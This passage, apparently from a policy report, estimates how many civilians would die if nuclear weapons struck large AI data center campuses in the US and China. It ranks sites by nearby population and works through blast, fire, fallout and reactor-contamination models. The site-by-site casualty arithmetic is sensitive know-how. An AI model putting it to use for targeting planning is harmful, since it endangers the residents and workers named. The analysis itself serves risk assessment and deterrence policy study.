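Frontier AI campuses are a tiny fraction of all data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, covers 99 AI sites, most in the United States. It uses satellite images, permits and company documents to estimate each site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to its computing hardware. The estimates total 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

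The table lists five large campuses in alphabetical order and gives rounded populations from the 2020 census. The distances are between towns, not from the campuses.

| Campus | IT power (megawatts) | Nearby towns and cities |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 now | Abilene, 125,000; Fort Worth is about 140 miles east |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee and Mississippi | 1,246 now | Memphis, 633,000; Southaven, 55,000 |
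| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 planned for 2028 | Mount Pleasant, 28,000; Racine, 78,000, next to it; Milwaukee, 577,000, a little over 20 miles north |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 planned for 2028 | Rayville, 3,300; Monroe, 48,000, about 20 miles west |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 now; 1,925 planned for 2028 | New Carlisle, under 2,000; South Bend, 103,000, about 13 miles east |

Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has the most people nearby of the five. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites to map nitrogen dioxide from the gas turbines that power the campus from Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee border. About 116,100 people live where pollution rose most, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. About two in five are children (30,100) or aged 65 or older (18,000).

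This count covers only the polluted area, which extends mainly north from the turbines, so it leaves out many people who live equally close in other directions. It is therefore not an estimate of how many people an explosion would put at risk, but it does show that well over 100,000 people live within a few miles of one of the world's largest AI sites.

The data center campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is surrounded by fields but is part of South Bend's metropolitan area. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) describes a 1,200-acre campus on former farmland. Amazon built it, and Anthropic uses it for its AI models. St. Joseph County, which contains both New Carlisle and South Bend, has about 273,000 residents.

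Abilene is surrounded by ranchland and far from the next large city, so a strike on the campus there would threaten fewer people at long range than a strike near Memphis or Milwaukee. But Abilene itself has about 125,000 residents, who would still be in danger.

Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, is to become the largest of the five. Mount Pleasant is part of a nearly continuous line of towns along Lake Michigan, with Milwaukee to the north and Chicago just under 60 miles to the south. Most of the region's people live outside Mount Pleasant, so its population alone understates how many live around the campus.

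Hyperion, which Meta is building in Richland Parish in northeastern Louisiana, comes closest to what advocates of remote siting have in mind. The parish, equivalent to a county, had about 20,000 people in 2020, or about 36 per square mile. The nearest city with more than 100,000 people is Jackson, Mississippi, about 90 miles to the east.

The other two of the five largest operating campuses are near big cities. Meta's Prometheus is on the outskirts of Columbus, Ohio, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta is south of Atlanta. The planned campus that Epoch AI calls Stargate New Mexico is in Doña Ana County, which has about 220,000 residents and borders both El Paso, Texas, and the Mexican city of Ciudad Juárez. American census data has another limit here, because it leaves out the about 1.5 million people in Juárez.

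So far, developers have put most of the largest American campuses on the edges of cities or in smaller cities, and only a few in empty country. This could change, since some of the biggest proposals, such as the one in rural Utah, are for much emptier places.

### Northern Virginia

Northern Virginia has the largest data center market in the world. It had 13 percent of reported global capacity in 2024, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. Three suburban counties near Washington, D.C. (Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax) had about 80 percent of Virginia's data centers. Many of these run websites, cloud storage and other services rather than training AI models.

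FFXnow's *Fairfax County leads state in data centers near residential neighborhoods* gives JLARC's results for each county. The table adds July 2025 population estimates from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Loudoun County, Virginia*, *Prince William County, Virginia* and *Fairfax County, Virginia*.

| County | Data center sites | Within 200 feet of residential land | Within 500 feet of residential land | Residents |
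|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun | 71 | 24 percent | 34 percent | 449,749 |
| Prince William | 24 | 21 percent | 21 percent | 502,966 |
| Fairfax | 20 | 55 percent | 70 percent | 1,167,873 |

Across Virginia, 29 percent of data center sites are within 200 feet of land zoned for housing, and more than 60 percent are over 500 feet away. JLARC measured between property lines, so the data center buildings and homes are farther apart than these figures. Some of the land zoned for housing may also have no homes on it yet.

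JLARC was studying noise and other nuisances, for which a few hundred feet can matter. But a 100-kiloton explosion would destroy typical houses up to about 2 miles away, so homes 200 feet and 500 feet from a data center would be in nearly the same danger. Casualties would depend far more on how many people are within several miles than on how close the nearest homes are.

Estimates of the number of data centers in Loudoun vary widely. *Powerless*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles (de Villa Bourke, 2026), puts the number operating at 200, nearly three times JLARC's 71. The most likely reason is that JLARC counted sites, which can each have several buildings. The NYU study found 610 in the whole Washington metropolitan area, including planned ones. A casualty estimate that treated neighboring buildings as separate places could count the same residents several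 times.

A county's average density can also mislead. Loudoun had 816 people per square mile in 2020 and Prince William had 1,438, but Loudoun's people are very unevenly spread. Census Reporter's *Loudoun County (West & South)*, which uses Census Bureau survey data for 2024, shows about 160,000 people on 421 square miles, or 381 per square mile. That leaves about 283,000 people on about 95 square miles, or roughly 3,000 per square mile. This denser part includes Ashburn, a center of the region's data center industry. Census Reporter's *Loudoun County (East Central)* gives a density of 2,645 people per square mile for an area covering part of Ashburn and Dulles Airport.

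A circle with a five-mile radius would contain about 235,000 people at the average density of this crowded part of Loudoun, and about 2,800 at the average density of Richland Parish. Remote siting can therefore reduce the number of people nearby by a factor of more than 80. This is the best case for city avoidance, but it compares places at opposite extremes and doesn't count people farther downwind.

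Homes and data centers in Northern Virginia are also getting closer together. JLARC found that suitable land was running short, which made developers more willing to consider sites near neighborhoods. Officials in Loudoun and Prince William had recently approved several projects next to housing, including at least two that bordered an elementary school. Fairfax tightened its rules in 2024 but still allows data center buildings as close as 200 feet to residential property.

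### China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" hubs

In 2022, China launched a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to move some computing from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheaper land and electricity. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that a year later the country had 633 large and very large data centers. The plan names eight national hubs. Four are in the inland regions of Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, which are mostly less crowded than the coast. The other four serve some of China's most populous regions, those around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou–Hong Kong and Chengdu–Chongqing.

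The table gives rounded populations from China's 2020 census for five places in the inland hubs, with approximate densities and distances.

| City | Population | People per square mile | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohhot, Inner Mongolia | 3.4 million | 520 | Includes Horinger County, whose main town is about 30 miles south of central Hohhot |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 1.7 million | 80 | About 70 miles east of Hohhot and 190 miles from Beijing |
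| Guiyang, Guizhou | 6.0 million | 1,900 | The Gui'an New Area, a development zone, is about 20 miles southwest of the city center |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | 1.1 million | 160 | About 90 miles from Yinchuan, a city of 2.9 million |
| Qingyang, Gansu | 2.2 million | 210 | About 125 miles from Xi'an, a city of 13 million |

The Chinese "cities" in these figures are administrative regions that include farms, villages and separate towns. Ulanqab covers about 21,000 square miles, more than twice the area of New Jersey, and averages about 80 people per square mile. Its 1.7 million residents do not all live near its data centers. Many live in the central urban district, and large parts of the region are nearly empty. The population of a whole Chinese city is therefore an upper limit on how many local people could be close to a campus, and its average density may greatly understate the density around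 a campus at the urban edge.

Guiyang's average density is more than twice Loudoun's, and the Gui'an New Area lies between Guiyang and Anshun, a city of about 2.5 million people. Gui'an is remote only in comparison with cities like Shanghai or Shenzhen. Zhongwei and Ulanqab are more remote, at least outside their urban centers.

Epoch AI has estimated the size of campuses in two of these places. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the telecommunications company Huawei's campus has 170 megawatts of IT power and should reach 351 megawatts in early 2028. The page cites a report that the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, but its second phase is unconfirmed. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a campus whose chips may belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and estimates its power at 221 megawatts now and 700 by late 2027.

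Both are small compared with the largest American data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's AI computing capacity at about 7 percent of Colossus 2's in early November 2026. If China's computing is spread over more and smaller campuses, an attacker would have to hit more places to destroy a given share of it. Total casualties could then be high even if casualties at any one site were low.

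Ulanqab is inland, but it is less than half as far from Beijing as the Ordos missile field is. A single explosion there would spread much less fallout than the attack on Ordos that Philippe and Stepanov simulated, but a casualty estimate for Ulanqab should still include Beijing when the wind blows east.

Policy places some data centers in Inner Mongolia, but others are still in the east. Huawei also has a campus in Wuhu, a city of 3.6 million people in the Yangtze Delta region.

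### People the census misses

The gap between nighttime and daytime populations differs from county to county. Employers in Loudoun had about 192,000 workers on their payrolls in 2023, or 43 for every 100 residents, while those in Prince William had about 120,000, or 24 per 100. Many more of Prince William's residents probably leave the county to work, so its nighttime population is a less accurate estimate of its daytime population. Dulles Airport adds tens of thousands of passengers on an ordinary day, most of whom live elsewhere.

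Data centers have few permanent staff. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. De Villa Bourke cites an average of 10 employees per facility, based on federal statistics that define data centers broadly, and suggests 20 to 30 for larger ones. If Loudoun has 200 data centers with 10 to 50 workers each, they employ 2,000 to 10,000 people. That is 1 to 5 percent of the county's jobs, so almost everyone near these buildings has no connection with them.

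At a remote campus, the staff can be a large share of the people nearby. The New Carlisle campus is planned to have 30 buildings. If each had 50 workers, the total of 1,500 would be close to the town's population. They would work in shifts, so fewer would be there at any one time.

Construction crews are much larger. JLARC reports that a single data center building takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 people working on it at the busiest stage. On a big campus, work on the next building often starts as soon as one is finished, so construction can last up to seven years. When Meta announced its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in 2024, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak, equal to a quarter of the parish's population. Many of them would come from elsewhere and live nearby in temporary housing, where the census would not normally count them as residents.

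MAIM is meant to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, so a government's motive to attack may be strongest while a campus is still growing. At that stage, the campus might hold a few hundred operators and several thousand builders, so a headcount estimated for the finished site could be too low.

Schools also bring many children close to data centers during the day. *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that Brown University researchers counted 1,878 public schools within a mile of a data center that is operating or approved for construction, including 602 in California. At the national average of about 500 pupils per school, more than 900,000 children attend these schools. Most probably live in the same area, so adding them to the number of residents would count many of them twice. The number of pupils is more useful for estimating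 who is in danger at a given hour, and it also matters because children are more sensitive to radiation than adults.

Rural sites can have schools nearby too. In Coweta County, Georgia, officials rezoned 832 rural acres for a campus whose closest building would be about 1,000 feet from an elementary school. In northeastern Louisiana, a school closed its playground because thousands of trucks passed each day on their way to Meta's site.

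No similar national count seems to exist for hospitals. The census counts most short-stay patients at their home addresses, so population maps do not show how many people are in a hospital on a given day. City hospitals may have hundreds of patients who cannot easily move to a basement. Rural counties usually have fewer patients and hospital beds, and a seriously injured worker at a remote campus might need treatment in another county.

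## How many people might die at a crowded site and at a remote one?

Direct deaths depend heavily on population density. In the worked example below, an explosion the size of Hiroshima's kills about 8,000 people in a dense suburb and about 110 residents of a thinly settled county. A one-megaton explosion kills between 138,000 and 444,000 people in the suburb, depending on how far fire spreads, and about 1,800 in the county. These figures are this report's own illustration using invented places, not published estimates or forecasts for any real site. They leave out workers on the site, nearby towns and fallout. At a remote site, any one of these can add more deaths than the basic calculation counts.

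### The places and the weapons

Each place has the same number of people on every square mile. The densities are round numbers close to census figures:

- The dense suburb has 3,000 people per square mile, about as many as the built-up part of a large suburban county.
- The edge of a mid-sized city has 1,000, an average of housing on one side and fields on the other.
- The thinly settled county has 40, which is typical of farming country in the rural South.

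The example uses only two yields, Hiroshima's 15 kilotons and the one megaton that OTA used for its city studies, because both have published casualty figures. It first assumes that both explosions are air bursts, so there is no significant fallout.

### Deaths under the overpressure model

The first step is to find how far each level of overpressure reaches. For a one-megaton air burst, OTA puts 5 psi at 4.4 miles, and Postol puts 2 psi at 12 kilometers (7.5 miles). OTA doesn't list a distance for 12 psi, but it puts 20 psi at 0.8 miles and 10 psi at 3.0 miles, so 12 psi should be at about 2.5 miles. We rounded the death rates OTA used for Detroit.

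| Overpressure | Distance (miles) | Area (square miles) | Death rate | Area × death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 psi | 0–2.5 | 19.6 | 100% | 19.6 |
| 5–12 psi | 2.5–4.4 | 41.2 | 50% | 20.6 |
| 2–5 psi | 4.4–7.5 | 115.9 | 5% | 5.8 |
| Total | | 176.7 | | 46.0 |

The total in the last column is the lethal area, 46 square miles. If people are spread evenly, the number of deaths is this area times the population density. In the suburb, with 3,000 people per square mile, that is 138,000 deaths.

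For a 15-kiloton weapon, the area exposed to any overpressure is smaller than for a 1-megaton weapon by a factor of (1,000/15)^(2/3), or about 16.4. The lethal area falls from 46 square miles to 2.8. Distances shrink by a factor of the square root of 16.4, or about 4.1, so the blast reaches 12 psi out to 0.6 miles, 5 psi out to 1.1 and 2 psi out to 1.8. In the suburb, with 3,000 people per square mile, a lethal area of 2.8 square miles means 8,400 deaths.

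"Deaths" here means deaths within about two months. Harwell (1985), in *Experiences and Extrapolations from Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, reports that about 90 percent of those who died of acute injuries died within two weeks, and most of the rest by the end of the eighth week. These figures exclude cancers, which came years later.

### Deaths under the conflagration model

The conflagration model estimates deaths from a circle of fire instead of rings of overpressure. In Daugherty and colleagues' middle version, the circle has a radius of 12 kilometers. The model assumes that everyone in the inner 314 square kilometers dies, along with half the people in the surrounding 138, which gives a lethal area of 383 square kilometers (148 square miles). Outside the circle, the overpressure is below 2 psi, and under OTA's rates almost nobody dies at that level.

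At 15 kilotons, the fire has the same 2-kilometer radius as Hiroshima's, and about half the people inside it die. The fire covers 12.6 square kilometers, so it adds half that, 6.3 square kilometers or 2.4 square miles, to the lethal area. Another 5 percent of the people between the fire and the 2-psi line die, which brings the lethal area to 2.7 square miles. This is almost the same as the overpressure model's 2.8, which is expected because both models start from what happened in Hiroshima.

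The table multiplies each lethal area by each density and rounds the results.

| Place | 15 kt, overpressure | 15 kt, conflagration | 1 Mt, overpressure | 1 Mt, conflagration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense suburb | 8,400 | 8,100 | 138,000 | 444,000 |
| Edge of a mid-sized city | 2,800 | 2,700 | 46,000 | 148,000 |
| Thinly settled county | 110 | 110 | 1,800 | 5,900 |

A one-megaton explosion in the suburb would kill about 200,000 people if the fire radius were 8 kilometers and about 720,000 if it were 15 kilometers, the smallest and largest radii Daugherty and colleagues considered.

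Under the overpressure model, many more people would be injured than killed. At OTA's injury rates, a one-megaton explosion would injure as many people as live in about 130 square miles, or roughly 390,000 in the suburb and 5,200 in the county. Some of the injured would die without treatment.

### Density, yield and fire compared

The toll is 75 times higher in the suburb than in the county because the suburb is more densely populated. Raising the yield from 15 kilotons to one megaton increases the toll about 16-fold under the overpressure model and 55-fold under the conflagration model. The two models give almost the same toll at 15 kilotons, but at one megaton the conflagration model's toll is three times higher. So for a site in very empty country, the dispute over fire matters less than how few people live nearby.

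At one megaton, the choice between the conflagration and overpressure models changes the estimated deaths at least as much as moving the site from the suburb to the city's edge, which cuts deaths by a factor of three. If the conflagration model is right, a one-megaton explosion at the city's edge kills slightly more people than the overpressure model predicts for the suburb.

The conflagration figure for the county is hard to believe because the county has so little to burn. With 2.5 people to a house, 40 people per square mile means 16 houses. If each covers 2,000 square feet, buildings take up about 0.1 percent of the land. In the calculations that Postol cites for a lightly built city, buildings cover 15 percent of the outer belt. A wildfire could still spread through dry grass or forest, but many people might have time to escape it. The overpressure figure of 1,800 is the better estimate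 for most farmland. By the same arithmetic, houses cover about 9 percent of the suburb, not counting shops and warehouses, so the conflagration figure there is possible but uncertain.

### The people at work

The table counts only residents. Suppose a finished campus has 500 people on shift and a campus under construction has 5,000 workers. Assuming they all die gives an upper limit, since a large campus can extend beyond the area where a small explosion kills everyone.

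In the county, a 15-kiloton explosion at the finished campus would kill about 610 people, 500 of them at work. During construction it would kill about 5,100, nearly all of them builders. The county case best fits the idea of a strike that spares the surrounding population, but the builders are civilians too. The toll would be in the low hundreds only if the explosion were small, the site nearly empty and no town close by.

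Even in this sparsely populated county, a one-megaton strike on a finished campus kills 2,300 people, 1,800 of them residents. In the suburb, the 500 workers add only 6 percent to the death toll at 15 kilotons and less than half a percent at one megaton.

### Day or night

If a fifth of the suburb's residents commute elsewhere, a daytime 15-kiloton explosion kills about 6,700 residents instead of 8,400. Adding 500 people on shift brings the toll to 7,200. A suburb with many offices could have more people by day than by night, as downtown Detroit did, and its toll would then be higher during the day.

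The death toll at the remote site depends far more on the time of day. If 5,000 builders work there during the day and sleep in a town out of range, the small weapon would kill more than 40 times as many people by day as at night. If they sleep in temporary housing beside the site, the difference mostly disappears.

More people are also outdoors during the day, and the flash can burn them. OTA assumed that anyone exposed to more than 6.7 calories of heat per square centimeter would eventually die. Its Detroit figures imply that a one-megaton surface burst delivers this much heat out to about 6 miles when visibility is 10 miles. On a clear summer weekend afternoon, with a quarter of the people exposed, burns would add about 18 square miles to the overpressure model's lethal area of 46, causing another 53,000 deaths in the suburb and 700 in the county. These additions are probably low, because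 an air burst would burn people somewhat farther away. The conflagration model already includes most of these deaths.

### A town a few miles away

People in a rural county are not spread evenly across it. A county of 500 square miles with 20,000 residents has the average density used in the example, 40 people per square mile. If half of them live in one town and the rest are spread out at 20 per square mile, the average is the same, but the death toll depends on where the town is.

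| Distance from the explosion to the town | Deaths, 15 kt | Deaths, 1 Mt |
|---|---|---|
| No town; everyone evenly spread | 110 | 1,800 |
| 1 mile | 5,100 | 10,900 |
| 3 miles | 60 | 5,900 |
| 6 miles | 60 | 1,400 |
| 10 miles | 60 | 900 |

These figures use the overpressure model and treat the town as a single point. A real town is a mile or more across, so the toll would change less abruptly with distance. Still, assuming an evenly spread population overstates the deaths from a strike in most of the county and greatly understates them near the town.

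A few miles of separation keeps the town out of range of the small weapon's blast, but not the large one's. The distance that makes a site "remote" therefore depends on which weapon the attacker uses, and whoever picks the site cannot know that in advance.

The two models' estimates differ most for a bigger town at a middle distance. For a city of 100,000 people centered 6 miles (about 10 kilometers) from a one-megaton explosion, OTA's rates give 5 percent deaths, or 5,000. The conflagration model gives close to 100,000 if the fire has a radius of 12 kilometers, because the city is then within its inner zone. If the radius is only 8 kilometers, the city is outside the fire and the estimate drops back to about 5,000. The gap between the models can therefore be 20-fold, compared with threefold in the even-density table. The higher figure also assumes that the fire reaches or starts throughout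 the city, which would depend on the buildings, the weather and the ground in between.

### Fallout toward the town or away from it

A surface burst would add fallout, but its blast would cover less ground. Based on OTA's rings for its Detroit surface burst, the lethal area at one megaton is 18.6 square miles, compared with 46 for the air burst. That would mean about 56,000 direct deaths in the suburb, 18,600 at the city's edge and 740 in the county.

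Suppose there is also a town of 10,000 people 20 miles from the county site, well beyond the blast. If the wind blows away from the town, fallout kills no one there. If it blows toward the town at 15 miles per hour, the cloud arrives a little over an hour after the explosion. The number of deaths then depends on the town's position in the plume and the shelter people find.

OTA's fallout maps mark where people with no protection would receive 3,000, 900 and 300 rem in the first week. Dividing those doses by a protection factor, and applying OTA's rates of 10 percent deaths at 300 rem and at least 90 percent above 600, gives these tolls for the town:

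| Protection during the first week | 3,000 rem outdoors | 900 rem outdoors | 300 rem outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nearly 10,000 | nearly 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone has a factor of 3 | nearly 10,000 | 1,000 | few |
| Half have a factor of 3, half a factor of 10 | about 5,500 | about 500 | few |
| Everyone has a factor of 10 | 1,000 | few | few |

The third row uses the mix of shelter that Daugherty and colleagues considered realistic. With that mix, total deaths rise from 740 to about 6,200 if the wind puts the town on the 3,000-rem line. A city of 100,000 on the same line would have about 55,000 deaths, three times as many as the explosion itself kills at the city's edge. For a surface burst of this size, wind direction can matter more than the population density around the site.

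Fallout can also kill people in farmland under the plume. Each 100 square miles of the county has 4,000 residents, and about 2,200 of them would die if the whole area received 3,000 rem. The plume can also reach far beyond one county. In OTA's Detroit case, it could cause acute radiation sickness in Cleveland, about 90 miles away.

A 15-kiloton surface burst makes far less fallout. If the small weapon gets all its energy from splitting atoms and the large one gets half, the small one produces about a thirty-third as much radioactive material. But radiation from a small explosion can still kill many people nearby. Peace and Health Blog (2008) describes a 2002 *British Medical Journal* study that modeled a 12.5-kiloton explosion at ground level near the port of New York, one of the most crowded cities in America. The study estimated 52,000 immediate deaths and another 210,000 from radiation,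 about four times as many.

The immediate deaths can also be used as a rough check on the arithmetic. Scaled to 12.5 kilotons, OTA's surface-burst rings give a lethal area of 1.0 square mile, so 52,000 deaths would require about 52,000 people per square mile. Manhattan has more than 70,000 residents per square mile, but part of any port area is water, so the lower density is plausible.

### Shelter from blast

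Ordinary shelter protects better against fallout than against blast. In the town on the 3,000-rem line, raising everyone's protection factor from 3 to 10 would save about 9,000 of 10,000 people. Residents would have time to reach a basement before the main cloud arrived, if they knew it was coming.

Protection from blast requires a stronger shelter and a warning before the explosion. OTA describes a blast shelter as one that withstands about 10 psi. If everyone in the example were in such a shelter, and every shelter held up to 10 psi and failed above it, the one-megaton air burst would kill only the people inside the 10-psi ring, which covers about 28 square miles. Deaths would fall from 138,000 to 84,000 in the suburb and from 1,800 to 1,100 in the county. Fire could cancel much of this benefit in the suburb, and OTA warns that rubble can stay too hot to bear for days after a firestorm.

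### How the example compares with published estimates

Assuming that people are evenly spread can produce a large error, as OTA's Detroit case shows. About 1.32 million people lived within 7.4 miles of the explosion, in an area of 172 square miles, or roughly 7,700 per square mile. Multiplying that average by the surface burst's lethal area of 18.6 square miles gives 143,000 deaths. OTA counted the people in each ring and estimated 220,000. The estimate based on the average is about a third lower because people were concentrated close to the explosion.

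Assuming an even population density can also overestimate deaths. OTA's even density for Leningrad is about 25,900 people per square mile, which gives 1.2 million deaths over the air burst's lethal area of 46 square miles. OTA's own estimate was about double its toll for the same explosion over Detroit, or somewhat under 900,000. Leningrad had industrial districts and other uninhabited ground inside the rings, and its inhabited area was only 165 square miles, smaller than the circle within the 2-psi line. OTA also used a slightly different air burst, with a 5-psi ring up to 10 percent smaller in radius.

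These comparisons suggest that the example's figures for direct deaths are accurate to within a factor of about two if the average density is right and the overpressure model holds. They don't test the conflagration model, because OTA did not use it.

Once an explosion covers a whole town, the extra area a larger weapon reaches is mostly empty land. The 1945 bomb killed 118,661 people in Hiroshima by the count Harwell uses. Multiplying this by 16.4 for a one-megaton explosion would give 1.9 million deaths, more than the roughly 1.1 million people who lived in Hiroshima and its adjacent towns in 1980. A simulation for the 1980 city found 400,000 to 500,000 deaths from a surface burst, depending on the wind, and 600,000 from an air burst. These tolls are about three to five times the 1945 toll, although the yield was 67 times as great and the city had about three times as many people.

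The same limit applies to the suburb in the example. The fire with a radius of 12 kilometers covers about 175 square miles, and few suburbs have 3,000 people per square mile over an area that large. If the built-up part covered 95 square miles around the explosion and the rest were farmland, the conflagration model would give at most about 290,000 deaths, compared with 444,000 in the table. The true figure would be higher if the far side of the suburb bordered a city.

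Terrain can also change the toll. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than Hiroshima's, at about 21 kilotons, but Harwell puts the deaths there at more than 60,000, roughly half as many as in Hiroshima. Nagasaki had fewer people, and hills shielded much of the city. Hiroshima was flat, like much of the land that developers find easiest to build on.

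## What if a data center is next to a nuclear power plant?

A reactor beside a data center would probably add few deaths in the first days after a large nuclear explosion, because the weapon's own fallout is most intense then. The reactor would matter more later, because its fuel holds far more long-lived radioactivity than a weapon produces. If much of that escaped, more land would stay unsafe for years, and more people would lose their homes or develop cancer. Nobody knows how much would escape. Few data centers are next to reactors today, though many buy nuclear power from a distance.

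### Next door or on the same grid

The best-known American case is Amazon's campus beside the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. In the original deal, described in World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*, the power company Talen sold Amazon a 960-megawatt campus connected directly to the plant's two reactors. Federal regulators later refused to let Talen send more power over that connection. Tomich (2025), in *Amazon and Talen Energy expand nuclear power supply deal*, reports that Amazon was still building on the adjacent land in June 2025, when the companies agreed on a different arrangement. The new arrangement leaves the data center next to the reactors, but World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership* says the campus would draw its power through the public grid once Talen's partners had altered the transmission lines,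 which they expected to do in spring 2026.

About 55,000 people lived within 10 miles of the Susquehanna plant in 2010, and nearly 1.8 million lived within 50 miles. The area within 10 miles is rural, but it had about 174 people per square mile, more than four times the density of the sparsely populated county in the worked example.

Nuclear News' *Talen and Amazon expand their partnership for Pennsylvania* (2025) reports that the same contract may also supply other Amazon sites in the state. Most of the other well-known deals also rely on the grid. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor that its owner planned to restart at Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. An explosion at a data center many miles from its power station would not damage the reactor. The reactor would add to the danger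 only if someone attacked it too. That is conceivable, because *Superintelligence Strategy* includes power plants in its account of physical attacks.

Some developers want reactors on the data center campus itself. Fermi America's 2025 plans for a site near Amarillo, Texas, included four full-size reactors. Others prefer small reactors, and Amazon and Talen agreed to explore building some in Pennsylvania. A small reactor holds less radioactive material, roughly in proportion to its power if the fuel is the same age. But a one-gigawatt campus would need ten 100-megawatt reactors, which together would hold about as much radioactive material as one full-size reactor.

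China's commercial nuclear power plants are on or near the coast, far from the country's inland computing hubs, so moving computing inland also moves it away from reactors. The hubs that serve Shanghai and Guangzhou are in regions that also have nuclear plants.

### How a reactor's radioactivity compares with a weapon's

Reactors and nuclear weapons both split heavy atoms and leave radioactive fragments called fission products. The amount depends on how much energy the splitting releases. *Nuclear reactors in a war zone* (Ewing, 2022) equates a 20-kiloton weapon with one day's operation of a 1,000-megawatt reactor.

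That comparison is too low because it includes only the electricity. A reactor produces about three units of heat for every unit of electricity, and the amount of fission products depends on the total heat. A day's operation is therefore closer to 60 kilotons, and a year's is about 22 megatons. A one-megaton weapon that gets half its energy from fission makes as many fission products as a large reactor does in about eight days.

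The reactor is still a weaker source of radiation than the weapon at first. Most fission products decay quickly, and in a reactor that has run for years, many of these have already disappeared. A weapon makes all of its fission products at once. *Radioactive Fallout* (Shapiro, Harvey and Peterson, 1986) compared the gamma radiation from a one-megaton weapon that gets all its energy from fission to that from a large reactor core and ten years' worth of spent fuel (fuel removed from a reactor and stored).

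| Time after the explosion | Comparison of gamma radiation |
|---|---|
| First few days | The weapon's fallout is strongest |
| About 5 days | The reactor core matches the weapon |
| About 2 months | The spent fuel matches the weapon |
| About 1 year | The spent fuel matches the core, and the weapon's share is insignificant |

If a weapon got only half its energy from fission, radiation from the reactor would match radiation from the weapon sooner. By the time the weapon's share is insignificant, the total radiation is too weak to kill people quickly.

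OTA reached much the same conclusion in 1979. It expected that fallout containing material from a destroyed reactor would be little more intense or widespread than ordinary fallout on the first day, but would stay radioactive for considerably longer. Between two weeks and six months after an explosion, ordinary fallout weakens about 22-fold under the usual decay rule, while the radioactivity of a reactor core falls only three- or fourfold.

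This difference in timing helps explain why *Catastrophic Releases of Radioactivity*, a 1981 Scientific American article by the physicists Steve Fetter and Kosta Tsipis, concluded that the worst conceivable reactor accident would be far less destructive than a nuclear weapon, even if the weapon did harm only by radiation. That comparison treats the accident and the weapon as separate events. An explosion beside a reactor could combine the weapon's intense early fallout with the reactor's long-lasting contamination.

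Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who estimated the lethal dose at Hiroshima, studied that combination in the same year. He mapped where people would receive at least 100 rad in the year starting one month after a one-megaton explosion, first for the weapon alone and then for the weapon and a one-gigawatt reactor. Shapiro and colleagues reproduce his maps and conclude that a large reactor's material, if released, would account for most of the long-term dose.

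### How much land

Fallout from a nuclear weapon alone makes some land unusable for years. OTA estimated that the outer part of the plume from its hypothetical Detroit explosion would become safe by peacetime standards in two to three years, and the inner part in about ten. A reactor would add much more cesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity in 30 years and causes much of the lasting exposure.

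A large reactor whose fuel has produced the equivalent of two years of full-power output holds about 90 times as much cesium-137 as a one-megaton weapon that gets half its yield from fission produces. The figures that Shapiro and colleagues give for fallout areas imply that a hundredfold increase in radioactivity enlarges the area above a given dose about 46-fold. If all the cesium in the core escaped and spread as the weapon's fallout does, the area above a given level of cesium would be roughly 40 times as large as from the weapon alone. If a tenth escaped, it would be roughly seven times as large.

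The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much of the reactor's radioactive material escapes, which nobody can predict. Chernobyl's reactor released about 30 percent of its cesium, while the three damaged reactors at Fukushima released a few percent of theirs. Shapiro and colleagues used total dispersal as a worst case and acknowledged that a number of researchers considered it highly improbable. They expected a meltdown to contaminate a relatively small area compared with a core carried up into the explosion's cloud.

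A second dispute is about how much contamination people would accept. *Civil Defense Implications of the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Chester and Chester, 1976) examined a large nuclear war that also destroyed reactors and waste stores across the United States. Shapiro and colleagues scaled the results down to an industry of about 100 large reactors and found that about 60 percent of the country's grain-growing capacity would be on land above the peacetime limit for strontium-90, another long-lived fission product. Chester and Chester nevertheless concluded that the country could keep producing food under the looser limits it would probably adopt in an emergency. A single reactor would threaten far less farmland, and food from elsewhere could replace the lost harvest. People near the plant might still have to give up farms that met an emergency standard, because buyers could refuse the crops.

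### What the reactor does to the death toll

For a one-megaton surface burst, the reactor would hardly change the number of early deaths in the worked example. Even if all of the reactor's radioactive material rose into the cloud, the weapon would still account for most of the dose in the first 48 hours, when fallout is most dangerous.

The reactor could make more difference after a small explosion, because a small weapon produces less fallout of its own. Shapiro and colleagues thought the core might then contribute more of the dose than the weapon, even very early on. This matters for the argument about restraint, because the lowest casualty estimates assume small explosions in thinly populated places. A reactor next door would make those estimates unreliable, and the size of the error would depend on how much material escaped.

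Studies of all-out war are of little use for estimating the effects of a strike on a single campus next to a reactor. Shapiro and colleagues estimated that attacks on reactors would add less than 10 percent to the total American radiation dose in the first two days, partly because such a war would involve more than 1,000 other targets. If only one campus were struck, there would be no fallout from other targets, so the reactor would account for a larger share of the dose.

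Deaths from cancer would rise later, and a 30-day count would miss nearly all of them.

### Chernobyl

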